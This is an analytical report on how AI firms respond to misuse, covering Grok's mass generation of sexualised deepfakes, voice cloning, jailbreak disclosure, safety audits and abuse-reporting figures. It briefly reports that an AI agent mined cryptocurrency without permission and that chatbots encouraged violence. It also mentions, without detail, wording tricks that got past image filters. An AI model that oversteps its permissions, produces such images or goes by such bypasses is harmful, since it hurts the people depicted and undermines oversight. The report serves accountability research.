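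The Center argues that a user can go from a vague impulse to a detailed plan within minutes, because the chatbot gathers the information and never prompts him to stop. Character.AI also produced encouragement, which a map website does not provide. It is plausible but unproven that this speed and encouragement lead people to commit violence.

Real attackers have used chatbots. The Irish Examiner mentions a man who asked ChatGPT about explosives before blowing up a car outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, and a 16-year-old in Finland who allegedly used a chatbot to write a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three girls that May. These cases show that misuse like that in the scenarios happens, but not that either attack would have failed without the chatbot. They also don't include people who gave up after a chatbot refused to help.

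A company can also prevent an attack after its chatbot has given a bad answer, by noticing the conversation and calling the police. Meta said that in 2025 it contacted law enforcement more than 800 times about possible school attacks. That figure covers all of Meta, including Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so it may have little to do with Meta AI. Still, Meta has people who read and report threats, even though it had the second-worst score in the test, and a smaller firm with a better score might have nobody doing this.

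## Case histories of how firms responded to misuse

Evidence of how a firm responds to misuse of its product must come from real incidents in which the firm learned of the misuse and outsiders can date its actions.

The response time for each incident runs until a measure works when tested. A shorter interval ends when the firm first limits the misuse, for example by blocking a type of request or closing an account. A firm can be quick to set a first limit but slow to reach a measure that works when tested, as xAI was with Grok.

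### A one-day fix that did not last

People can use Grok through its own website and app, inside the social network X, or by tagging its public X account, @Grok. The account replies in the thread, so everyone there, including the person whose photograph it edited, can see the images it makes. xAI enabled the account to generate images in March 2025 and to edit them about a month later, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026).

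Misuse followed within weeks. Newcombe reports that Kolin Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, found users replying to women's photographs with requests for Grok to undress the women. Grok refused to show them naked but put them in lingerie or bikinis. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* (Maiberg, 2025) first reported the misuse on 6 May, when dozens of users appeared to be making such requests.

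xAI seems to have acted within about a day. Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* found that Grok now refused similar requests about images posted after 7 May. The article also noted that Grok had reportedly stopped putting Kamala Harris in bikinis some time earlier, and asked why the same rule had not covered every recognisable person. xAI had dealt with one complaint at a time, and the May fix was no broader. Spitfire News' *Is Grok liable for sexual harassment?* described further sexual harassment through Grok after it.

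In July xAI introduced a new image model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving the face of the person in the original picture. X Corp., the sister company that runs X, had assessed the privacy risks of the previous model but did not add Grok Imagine to its assessment until March 2026. In its own assessment, xAI considered that people might use Grok for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but the Commissioner found that it rated the periodic creation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk. When xAI gave that rating, it had already had to stop users from publicly undressing women in images.

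### Eleven days of mass misuse

On 23 and 24 December 2025 xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures posted by other people. Users soon found innocent-sounding wording that got past Grok's filters. X Corp. told the Commissioner that it learned of the problem on 28 December, started its crisis protocol the same day and began searching for offending images.

The public saw little of this. News reports quoted Grok's apology for making a sexualised image of two young girls. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) pointed out that a user had asked Grok to write the apology, and that xAI itself had said nothing for days.

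On 31 December Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the @Grok account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before his posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, a fourteenfold increase. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

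Musk wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This policy of punishing users did little for the victims. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) describes how Maddie, a 23-year-old student, found on New Year's Day that two strangers had used Grok to undress her in a photograph taken at a bar. She and her friends reported the images and heard nothing. When she reported another post by one of the men, X told her that it broke no rules.

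X imposed its first broad limit on 8 January according to the Commissioner, or 9 January according to many news reports, when it stopped the @Grok account from making images for anyone without a paid subscription. Critics quoted in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) called this "insulting" and "not effective". The companies told the Commissioner that on the same day they had also blocked the account from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. But according to Futurism (2026), paying users could still digitally undress people on command.

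The Commissioner judged X Corp.'s response too slow because eleven days had passed since the crisis protocol began. X Corp. disagreed, and its updated privacy assessment cited the incident as evidence that the protocol was effective.

xAI had reacted faster six months earlier. In July 2025, after a faulty weekend update, Grok began posting antisemitic messages and calling itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the account appeared to stop posting text replies the following Tuesday, and later stopped posting images too. This was a fault in the chatbot rather than misuse by users, and restoring an old version may be easier than building a filter. But the episode suggests that xAI could have switched off public image editing in December while it worked on a fix.

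### Four ways of counting the images

The most quoted figure, 6,700 images an hour, comes from the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, whose work *The Star* reported. Conger and colleagues made a separate estimate for *The New York Times*, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which also ran the test of ten chatbots, made a third. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics studied an earlier sample and updated that work in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026).

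| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oh | Posts by @Grok over 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 posted on 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million in eleven days |
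| AI Forensics | About 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | About half |

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and another to decide whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand and chose a conservative figure. The Center also used AI to help classify its sample, but it counted men and children too and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. These choices probably explain most of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million, because the sampling error in the Center's total is only about 30,000 either way.

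The estimate for children is less certain. The Decoder reports that the Center found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,000 across 4.6 million images. Because 101 is a small count, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging a person's age from a picture adds more doubt.

Oh's rate of 6,700 images an hour comes to about 160,000 a day, fewer than the daily averages of 200,000 and 270,000 implied by the two larger estimates. She may have missed some posts or picked a quieter day, but her figure does not seem to exaggerate the usual rate during the surge.

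These totals don't measure the number of victims, because one woman could appear in dozens of images, and other images showed people who had consented or who did not exist. They also leave out whatever people made privately on Grok's website and app.

The surge is also evidence about displacement. Nudifiers were available long before December 2025, yet Oh found that the other top five sites for such images averaged only 79 new ones an hour. Presumably, many of the people using Grok this way had not used those sites. If so many people started because a popular network offered a free button, removing it should make many of them stop. Counting images on other sites before and after the January limits could have tested this, but the published counts track only Grok over that period.

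### What the January block left open

On 14 January, after several governments had blocked Grok or opened investigations, X announced a wider restriction. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures to put real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X would also stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear through Grok on X, but only in places where such images were illegal. The quoted statement did not mention Grok's own website or app.

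The restrictions clearly reduced @Grok's public output of images showing people in minimal clothing. AI Forensics found that the share of such images had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Much of the sample from those two days predates the announcement, so the limits of 8 January probably caused a good part of the drop.

The companies told the Commissioner that they had extended their block to the website and app on 14 January. But AI Forensics reported that people could still make much more explicit images there, including full nudity, and as of 19 January it was still finding images of people who appeared to be minors. Conger and colleagues also found that the website and app still produced sexual content in private.

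Reuters ran the most direct test, described in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. Nine reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often saying that the person had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had warned that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the pictures would be used to degrade the person.

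Reuters asked xAI for comment and repeatedly received the reply "Legacy Media Lies". It waited five days and tested Grok again on 27 and 28 January. Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%), down from 82% in the earlier test. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence of improvement. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every one of the same or nearly identical requests.

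By March, X Corp. had told the Commissioner that its changes had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". The Commissioner could not tell what number the company had halved, and xAI provided no figures for the website and app. X Corp. had also removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users. xAI later said it had improved its detection of requests to alter clothing and barred non-subscribers from the website's main image tool.

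In June *WIRED* examined hundreds of public Grok links and found dozens of sexualised deepfakes, including several of famous women. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that the companies removed the deepfakes after *WIRED* asked about them. Researchers told *WIRED* that undressing images of real people had become less common since January, and users of deepfake forums were complaining about stricter moderation. Also in June, the Commissioner declared the case unresolved because the companies had not shown that their safeguards worked.

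xAI made Grok harder to misuse, especially in public, but more than thirteen months after the first report, no outside test had shown any of its measures to be sufficient.

### A large owner with a tiny safety team

xAI, Grok's owner, could have afforded to respond faster. It already belonged to the same group as X, and in February 2026 that group became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. In May, SpaceX told potential investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities tied to Grok.

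The group spent little of its wealth on preventing misuse. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents that reportedly show Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. If those figures are right, there were roughly 28 to 42 million users for each member of the team. A start-up with a million users and one safety engineer would have had far more safety staff per user.

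Vergnolle also studied X's three annual reports on risks to the public, which European law requires. None mentioned Grok as a risk, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

She argues that xAI removed safeguards, or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value. Competition could have encouraged that, since xAI had entered the market late, when ChatGPT already led it, and Musk marketed Grok as more irreverent than other chatbots. But rivals facing the same pressure refused the requests that Grok accepted, so competition may have tempted xAI to build a permissive chatbot without forcing it to.

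### Three firms of different sizes

ElevenLabs was a very small company when it opened its voice generator to the public in January 2023. Users of 4chan quickly cloned celebrities' voices and used them to read out racist and abusive texts. The press reported this on 30 January, and the company acknowledged the misuse that day. The next day it restricted voice cloning to paying customers, explaining that free, anonymous accounts had produced almost all of the malicious recordings.

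X also responded by requiring payment three years later. This deters casual misusers and makes the rest easier to identify, but a determined person can still subscribe. In January 2024 a political consultant used ElevenLabs' technology for automated calls that imitated President Biden and told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The company suspended the responsible account within about five days but did not fix the cause of the misuse. When the testing organisation Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products in 2025, ElevenLabs, by then worth billions, was one of four companies that only asked users to tick a box saying they had the right to clone a voice.

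In January 2024, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. On 25 January, the news site 404 Media traced them to a group whose members used Designer, a free image tool from Microsoft, then among the richest companies in the world. Designer rejected her full name but accepted slight variations. By 29 January, about four days after the report, Microsoft had blocked the variations the journalists knew about.

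The interval looks longer if it is measured from an earlier warning. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, said he had found a way in early December to get around the safeguards of DALL·E 3, the OpenAI model behind Designer. By his account, Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI and later asked him to delete a public letter about it. Both companies said his technique did not get past their safety systems. If Jones was right, Microsoft had almost eight weeks' notice, and it could refer the complaint to OpenAI because OpenAI had developed the model.

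In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of the company's role-play characters. The harm fell on a user rather than an outsider, so this was not misuse in the usual sense, but the company had to go through the same steps. It announced a pop-up directing users to a suicide helpline almost immediately, and in December it introduced a separate model for teenagers. Its ban on open-ended chats for under-18s did not take full effect until 25 November 2025, 399 days after the lawsuit.

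It is unclear how well the ban worked at first, because the test in which Character.AI encouraged violence ran in November and December, both before and after the deadline.

The quick measures in all these cases cost the firms little money. A pop-up drives away few customers, blocking variations on a singer's name drives away hardly any, and a paywall may even bring in money. Character.AI's ban came more than a year later and took away the main reason many teenagers used the product. This pattern fits the economic argument that competition should discourage firms from switching off popular features more than from repairing filters. A few well-known cases cannot prove that argument, though, and Character.AI was also facing more lawsuits and political attention by the time it acted.

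### The account that OpenAI did not report

A firm can detect misuse and ban the user, yet still fail to prevent the harm. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, over conversations about gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and banned it. Some reportedly wanted to tell the police, but the company decided the case did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm.

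On 10 February 2026 the former account holder killed eight people, most of them at the local school. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting, and the public learned about the earlier ban from *The Wall Street Journal* ten days later.

OpenAI then told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for reporting. Before referring a case, staff would no longer expect the user to have named a target, a method and a time. The company promised to give Canadian police a direct contact and to get better at detecting banned users who came back, as the attacker had by opening a second account. It said it would have reported the first account under the new rules.

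OpenAI banned the account promptly and did well by that measure. But closing an account protects a company's service more than it protects the public, because someone planning violence can open another account, use another chatbot or stop asking. The report to the police was the step that might have made a difference, and it came eight months late.

Nobody can know whether the police would have prevented the attack. They might have visited, found too little to act on and left. A low threshold for reporting users is also risky, because many people write about violence in fiction, in anger or in distress, and a visit from armed officers could harm some of them. Human review still matters after a company lowers its threshold, since OpenAI's reviewers rejected most of the automatic flags for DALL·E 2.

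Small size cannot explain OpenAI's decision either. The company had a detection system, reviewers and a policy, but the policy set the wrong threshold. A smaller firm without reviewers might never have seen the conversations or issued a ban.

### When an outsider reports a flaw

Firms can also learn of a problem before anyone is hurt. Researchers regularly find jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, and many want to tell the developer privately so it can fix the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe what happens when researchers try to report jailbreaks this way.

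One study found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting flaws. Both ran programmes that paid researchers for finding flaws related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Researchers first had to be accepted into the programme and sign a confidentiality agreement, which forbade disclosure without the company's consent. At Anthropic, this applied even to flaws it had already repaired. The companies graded the seriousness of each report themselves, using criteria the researchers could not see.

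Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it directed people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons but received no acknowledgement and had no way to describe a general technique rather than a single bad answer. They also dispute Google's argument, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

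xAI did give an email address for problems with its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a flaw that affected many kinds of dangerous request, and attached evidence. He received an automated reply and nothing more. Ten weeks later the company was dealing with the undressing scandal. The two problems were different, but a safety team of two or three people could explain the silence in one case and the delay in the other.

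Size is again a poor guide to how firms respond, because Google and Meta are much larger than Anthropic and OpenAI. Outside pressure explains more than size does. After the American government forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model over a reported flaw that helped with cyberattacks, the company opened a more generous channel for reporting such flaws. Anyone could use it without a confidentiality agreement, and researchers could warn other affected companies. Anthropic kept its stricter rules for weapons-related flaws, although those could do at least as much damage.

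Fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from responding to reports of misuse, because acknowledging a report creates a record that a future victim could use to show negligence. If firms avoid learning about harm to limit their liability, the threat of liability could slow the responses it is meant to encourage, unless courts treat ignoring a report as worse than fixing the problem slowly.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in better channels for reporting flaws, because Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. But their complaint covers companies that treat FAR.AI comparatively well. Gleave says these firms listen, then dispute how serious a flaw is, set their own deadlines and promise nothing.

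### A refusal and a rival's contract

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February and March 2026 was about a customer's intended use rather than misuse that had already happened. It shows what can happen when one firm refuses a use it considers harmful while its competitors are free to accept the customer.

Anthropic would not let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for the department's classified networks.

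OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns and that its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Critics replied that the wording still left a lot of room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. Within days Sam Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI strengthened the contract's limits on surveillance.

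Critics read this as almost complete displacement, because the customer found another supplier the same day. A government department with a large budget is harder to deter than someone who wants a nude picture and has to spend an evening looking for another tool. On OpenAI's reading, the department had to accept similar limits from its new supplier, and Anthropic's refusal may have made those limits harder to drop. Outsiders cannot tell which reading is right without seeing the full contracts and how the department uses the models.

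Consumers seemed to reward the refusal. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days. The chart reflects new interest and doesn't show how many people kept using Claude or paid for it, and most customers never hear of an ordinary refusal. But the episode is some evidence that a firm can gain business by being stricter than its rivals.

Around the time it refused to give in to a customer, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model. It might no longer delay one if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, which gave it more freedom to keep up with them. Calling the company simply "careful" would obscure the difference between these two decisions.

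### The intervals compared

The table leaves out the Pentagon dispute because it involved no misuse to correct. If a company first acted on the day of the report or the day after, the exact number of hours between the report and the action is uncertain.

| Case | First report | First limit | Days | Result when outsiders tested or checked it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ElevenLabs, voice cloning | 30 January 2023 | Paid accounts only, 31 January 2023 | 1 | Weak consent check still in place in 2025, after more than two years |
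| Microsoft, Designer | 25 January 2024 | Known prompts blocked by 29 January 2024 | 4 | Known prompts failed; a disputed earlier warning would make it about 8 weeks |
| Character.AI, minors | 22 October 2024 | Helpline pop-up, October 2024 | 0–1 | Ban on open-ended chats after 399 days; early effect unclear |
| xAI, first Grok reports | 6 May 2025 | Some requests refused from 7 May 2025 | 1 | Failed on a large scale by late December, after about 7½ months |
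| OpenAI, Tumbler Ridge | June 2025 | Account banned, June 2025 | Unknown | User opened a second account; police told after about 8 months |
| xAI, December surge | 28 December 2025 | Paid accounts only, 8 January 2026 | 11 | Still incomplete on 11 June 2026, after 165 days |

The smallest firm in the table acted within a day and one of the largest groups took eleven days, but the order would change with a different choice of cases. The first limits are also a poor guide to the final results. xAI responded within a day in May 2025, but people later misused Grok again.

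These cases are known because they became scandals. If a firm quietly fixes a hundred flaws within a day but leaves another open for months, the public will remember the one it left open. A nudifier that ignores every complaint may leave no timeline. The confidentiality agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe keep still more cases from becoming public, including some in which the developer may have responded well.

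Publicity also affects how firms respond. Microsoft acted within days when the victim was one of the most famous women in the world, while X did not answer Maddie's complaints even though Grok was already in the news. A list of scandals covers cases that embarrassed the firms, so it may overstate how quickly they respond to an ordinary victim.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent body that would receive reports about every developer's models, pass them on and publish how long each fix took. It would cover jailbreaks rather than complaints from victims, and small deployers might not take part. But even a partial log would include the dull cases that never reach the press, which are needed to compare large firms with small ones.

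## Audits of what firms publish and promise

There is no public log of how long repairs take, so audits are the closest thing to a systematic comparison of AI firms. Auditors read what companies publish, collect press and court reports about them, and grade every company on the same list of questions. An audit can cover more kinds of conduct than a product test and more companies than a few scandals would involve. But a company can earn marks by describing its work well, and a good policy may do nothing for a victim whose complaint goes unanswered.

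### Nine companies and seven graders

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A to F in the domains they knew about. Each developer's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

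The table shows three of the grades, whether the company answered the institute's survey, and the main incidents the institute listed for the graders.

| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Current harms | Survey | Incidents listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | B− | Answered | Hackers used its coding tool against about 30 targets; alleged role in a military strike on a school |
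| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | Answered | Violent crimes allegedly aided by ChatGPT; suicide and overdose lawsuits |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | Answered | Suicide lawsuits over Character.AI and Gemini |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | D− | Answered | Minors' access to romantic and sexual chatbots |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | C− | Answered | Collected more user data than users had authorised |
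| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | C− | No answer | An AI agent mined cryptocurrency without permission |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | No answer | Mass production of sexualised images by Grok |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | No answer | An open database exposed over a million records |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No answer | Hackers stole source code |

The overall grade is a poor measure of how a company responds to misuse. Only one indicator, "Major Safety Incidents & Response", directly covers what a company did after something went wrong. It is one of nine in the current harms domain, so if the graders weighted everything equally, it would be less than 2% of the overall score. Other indicators cover things like whistleblowing policies and plans for controlling AI that surpasses people.

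The current harms grade is more relevant, but it also includes watermarking, privacy, military work and four sets of safety benchmarks. The graders could weight these as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

### What the incident records contain

Only three of the nine incident records are mainly about people misusing a model to harm others. One concerns xAI, and another describes how Anthropic discovered in September 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into computer systems. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned affected organisations, worked with the authorities and published a report. Critics thought the report lacked the technical detail that other defenders needed.

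OpenAI's record includes three cases. In the Tumbler Ridge case, twelve employees had reportedly flagged the attacker's conversations. In South Korea, prosecutors allege that a woman asked ChatGPT about lethal combinations of alcohol and sedatives before serving laced drinks to three men, two of whom died. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave the gunman in a shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given factual answers available from public sources, and that the company had shared information about the suspect's account with the authorities. The institute recorded no change to the product for the South Korean or Florida case.

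The other records involve different problems. Mistral was the victim in its incident, and its F seems to come largely from poor benchmark results. Despite its failing overall grade, DeepSeek locked its exposed database within about half an hour of a warning from researchers, though it never replied to them. That incident involved a security hole rather than misuse of a model.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer much smaller than Meta, got a C− for current harms, while Meta got a D−. This is only weak evidence against the idea that small firms are less careful, because Z.ai's grade is harder to interpret than Meta's. Meta's low grade is credible, since its chatbot also did badly in the test with pretend teenagers. Graders knew about Meta's chatbots partly from documents unsealed in a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico, and they also cited the $375 million penalty in that case, which concerned the safety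 of Meta's platforms generally. Z.ai's record contains one complaint by a Chinese government agency. Nobody had forced Z.ai to hand over its internal messages, so the graders could not know whether it had fewer problems or had hidden them better.

The institute also appears to have filed survey answers under the wrong company. Its record for Alibaba Cloud includes answers about emergency plans, including a 24-hour duty roster and the ability to return every user to an older model within 12 hours, but Alibaba did not return the survey. The answers probably came from Z.ai, which did return it and which the institute praises elsewhere for its incident response. If so, the graders may have credited the wrong company with the preparation that matters most after misuse.

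### Grading from public documents

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and that poor disclosure is hard to distinguish from poor practice. This puts small firms at a disadvantage, because a careful company with 50 staff may have nothing to show the graders, whereas one with a policy department can publish a long safety framework.

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with the grades, the chance of this would be about one in 126. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps directly, because it gives the graders more evidence and is itself one of the indicators. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the edition for which it first failed to return the survey, and the missing survey may have contributed. Other possible causes are the Grok scandal,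 which happened between the two editions, and the institute's addition of the indicator on incidents.

Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose business customers add the safety controls they need (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). This is partly true, because a benchmark run on a bare model misses any filter a deployer would add. But Alibaba and Z.ai also release open-weight models, and both got a C− for current harms. Mistral could also publish a safety framework without giving up open weights.

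Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI and that several of the graders share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. These views probably lower the grades more than they change the ranking. All nine companies did badly on existential safety, the domain where the institute's views matter most, and leaving that domain out would hardly affect the ranking.

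### Who publishes figures on abuse

Some companies publish counts of the abuse they find. The most comparable figures are for child sexual abuse material, because US law requires online companies to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know about it. NCMEC adds what information it can and makes the reports available to the police.

| Company | Reports to NCMEC | Source of the count | What else is known |
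| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 126,597 in January–June 2026 | Its own website | Up from 75,027 in the same months of 2025 |
| Anthropic | 15,079 in January–June 2026 | Its own website | Gives the method of detection |
| xAI | Over 127,000 from January to 22 April 2026 | A letter to a senator | Over 90% of its 135,000 reports in 2025 were at first unusable |
| Amazon AI Services | About 1.1 million in 2025 | NCMEC | 99.6% were false alarms |
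| Invoke AI | 2,838 in 2025 | NCMEC | None had usable location information |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, an OpenAI report for 2025, and Anthropic's transparency hub (2026). xAI's total for 2026 comes from a company executive's answers to questions from Senator Chuck Grassley (Fernández, 2026). The rest come from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) and its later update, *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Google also publishes a count, but as of late 2025 the company did not say how many of the reports involved AI, according to the *WIRED* article *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*.

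OpenAI and Anthropic also publish accounts of individual misuse cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes one where a single subscriber used Claude to build a surveillance platform, and another where two people, apparently undergraduates in China, attacked roughly fifty organisations. Reports like these help other companies recognise the same methods. But each developer chooses which cases to publish and has little reason to include those it handled badly.

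### Why a high count can be a good sign

The number of reports a company files depends on how much abuse there is and how much of it the company finds, so a company that never looks has nothing to report. Suppose people misuse one product 1,000 times and its owner detects 80% of the cases, while people misuse another 5,000 times and its owner detects 4%. The first company files 800 reports and the second files 200, even though the second product has five times as much abuse.

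OpenAI filed about 8.4 times as many reports as Anthropic in the first half of 2026. Around seven times as many American adults used ChatGPT as used Claude, so the difference may mostly reflect the number of users. xAI filed about 1,130 reports a day, compared with OpenAI's 700, despite having far fewer users. Its product may attract more abusers, it may scan more thoroughly, or it may split one case into more reports. In late 2025, xAI had to resubmit reports covering 28,255 users. If those were all the users in its 135,000 reports for the year, it filed an average of nearly five reports per user.

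The total number of reports can be misleading, as it was in Amazon's case. NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) linked the rise in Amazon's reports to companies racing to get training data. Amazon had been scanning material it gathered to train AI models. When its staff later reviewed the reports, they confirmed 4,376 and retracted the false alarms. The million mistaken reports are therefore not evidence that competition made companies careless about data, though it may well have done so.

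Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, adds that a company may tick the "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's form because a user made an illegal image with AI or because the company found an old abuse photograph in its training data. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), reports from companies other than Amazon included over 7,000 about users who made or possessed AI-generated abuse material and over 30,000 about attempts to make it from an uploaded image and a written prompt. In another 145,000, users had tried to alter an abuse image without a written prompt. In 133,000 more, NCMEC could not tell how anyone had used AI.

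Details about how a company finds abuse are more useful than the total number of reports it makes. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. This works well for old material but misses newly generated images. Another 2,018 reports came from a classifier that looks for new material. A company that used only hash matching could publish a large number of reports while missing most of the abuse images its own image generator produced.

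Ban counts also need careful interpretation. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, compared with 1.1 million in the second half of 2024, according to Anthropic (2025). The newer figure explicitly covers breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries, so the rise need not mean ten times as much misuse. Anthropic also reversed 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals, a rate of about 11%, up from about 4% in the earlier period. Either its detection had become less accurate or its reviewers more willing to admit mistakes.

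### Reports that the police cannot use

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists the companies that filed at least 100 reports and left adequate location information out of more than half of them. Without that information, a report is harder to act on and so less likely to help a child. The AI companies on the list are Amazon AI Services, xAI, Invoke AI and Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI. They range from one of the world's richest companies to a small maker of image tools, so the list doesn't support the idea that bad reporting is mainly a problem of small firms. OpenAI, which filed tens of thousands of reports, is not on the list.

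Amazon told NCMEC that it had designed its system not to keep information about the content or the user. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes the company as saying it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would not be actionable. This limitation is reasonable for pictures collected from the public web, where there may be no user to identify, but it does not explain why nobody checked the pictures before sending a million reports.

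xAI's case provides a rare response time for the final step of a response, reporting to the authorities. Fernández writes that NCMEC pointed out the missing details in late 2025, that xAI promptly arranged a meeting, and that it had resubmitted the reports by 10 January 2026. NCMEC's version is less flattering. It met xAI's staff at their headquarters but had to take the problem to X Corp. before xAI corrected it. Both versions agree that xAI fixed its reports within a few months, during the same weeks in which it was failing to control Grok's images. Once again, the quicker fix was the cheaper one.

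The Senate Judiciary Committee credits Grassley's inquiry, which opened in April 2026, with improvements at all eight companies it covered. The committee counts xAI's resubmitted reports among these improvements, but xAI sent them three months before the inquiry opened. Political pressure more plausibly explains the changes at Amazon, which reviewed its million reports and added human checks, although NCMEC had already noticed better reporting from Amazon early in the year.

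None of the companies' published counts includes a response time, though response times can be measured. NCMEC sent over 172,000 notices in 2025 asking online services to remove images or videos, and removal took 2.6 days on average. An AI company could publish the same average for complaints about its image generator, along with the number of complaints it never answered.

### Promises that depend on rivals

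Competition has more clearly affected what companies promise. Several developers have safety policies that set out what they will do before they train or release a dangerous model. Some include competitor clauses, which let a company relax a commitment if its rivals do not match it.

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, was meant to make the company adopt stricter safeguards if a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, from February 2026, changed this. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures on its own.

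The promise to delay a dangerous model also became conditional. Axios quotes the February text, in which Anthropic promises to delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic itself judges whether it has that lead. It separately promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. Neither promise therefore binds it when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the economic models predict the most dangerous race.

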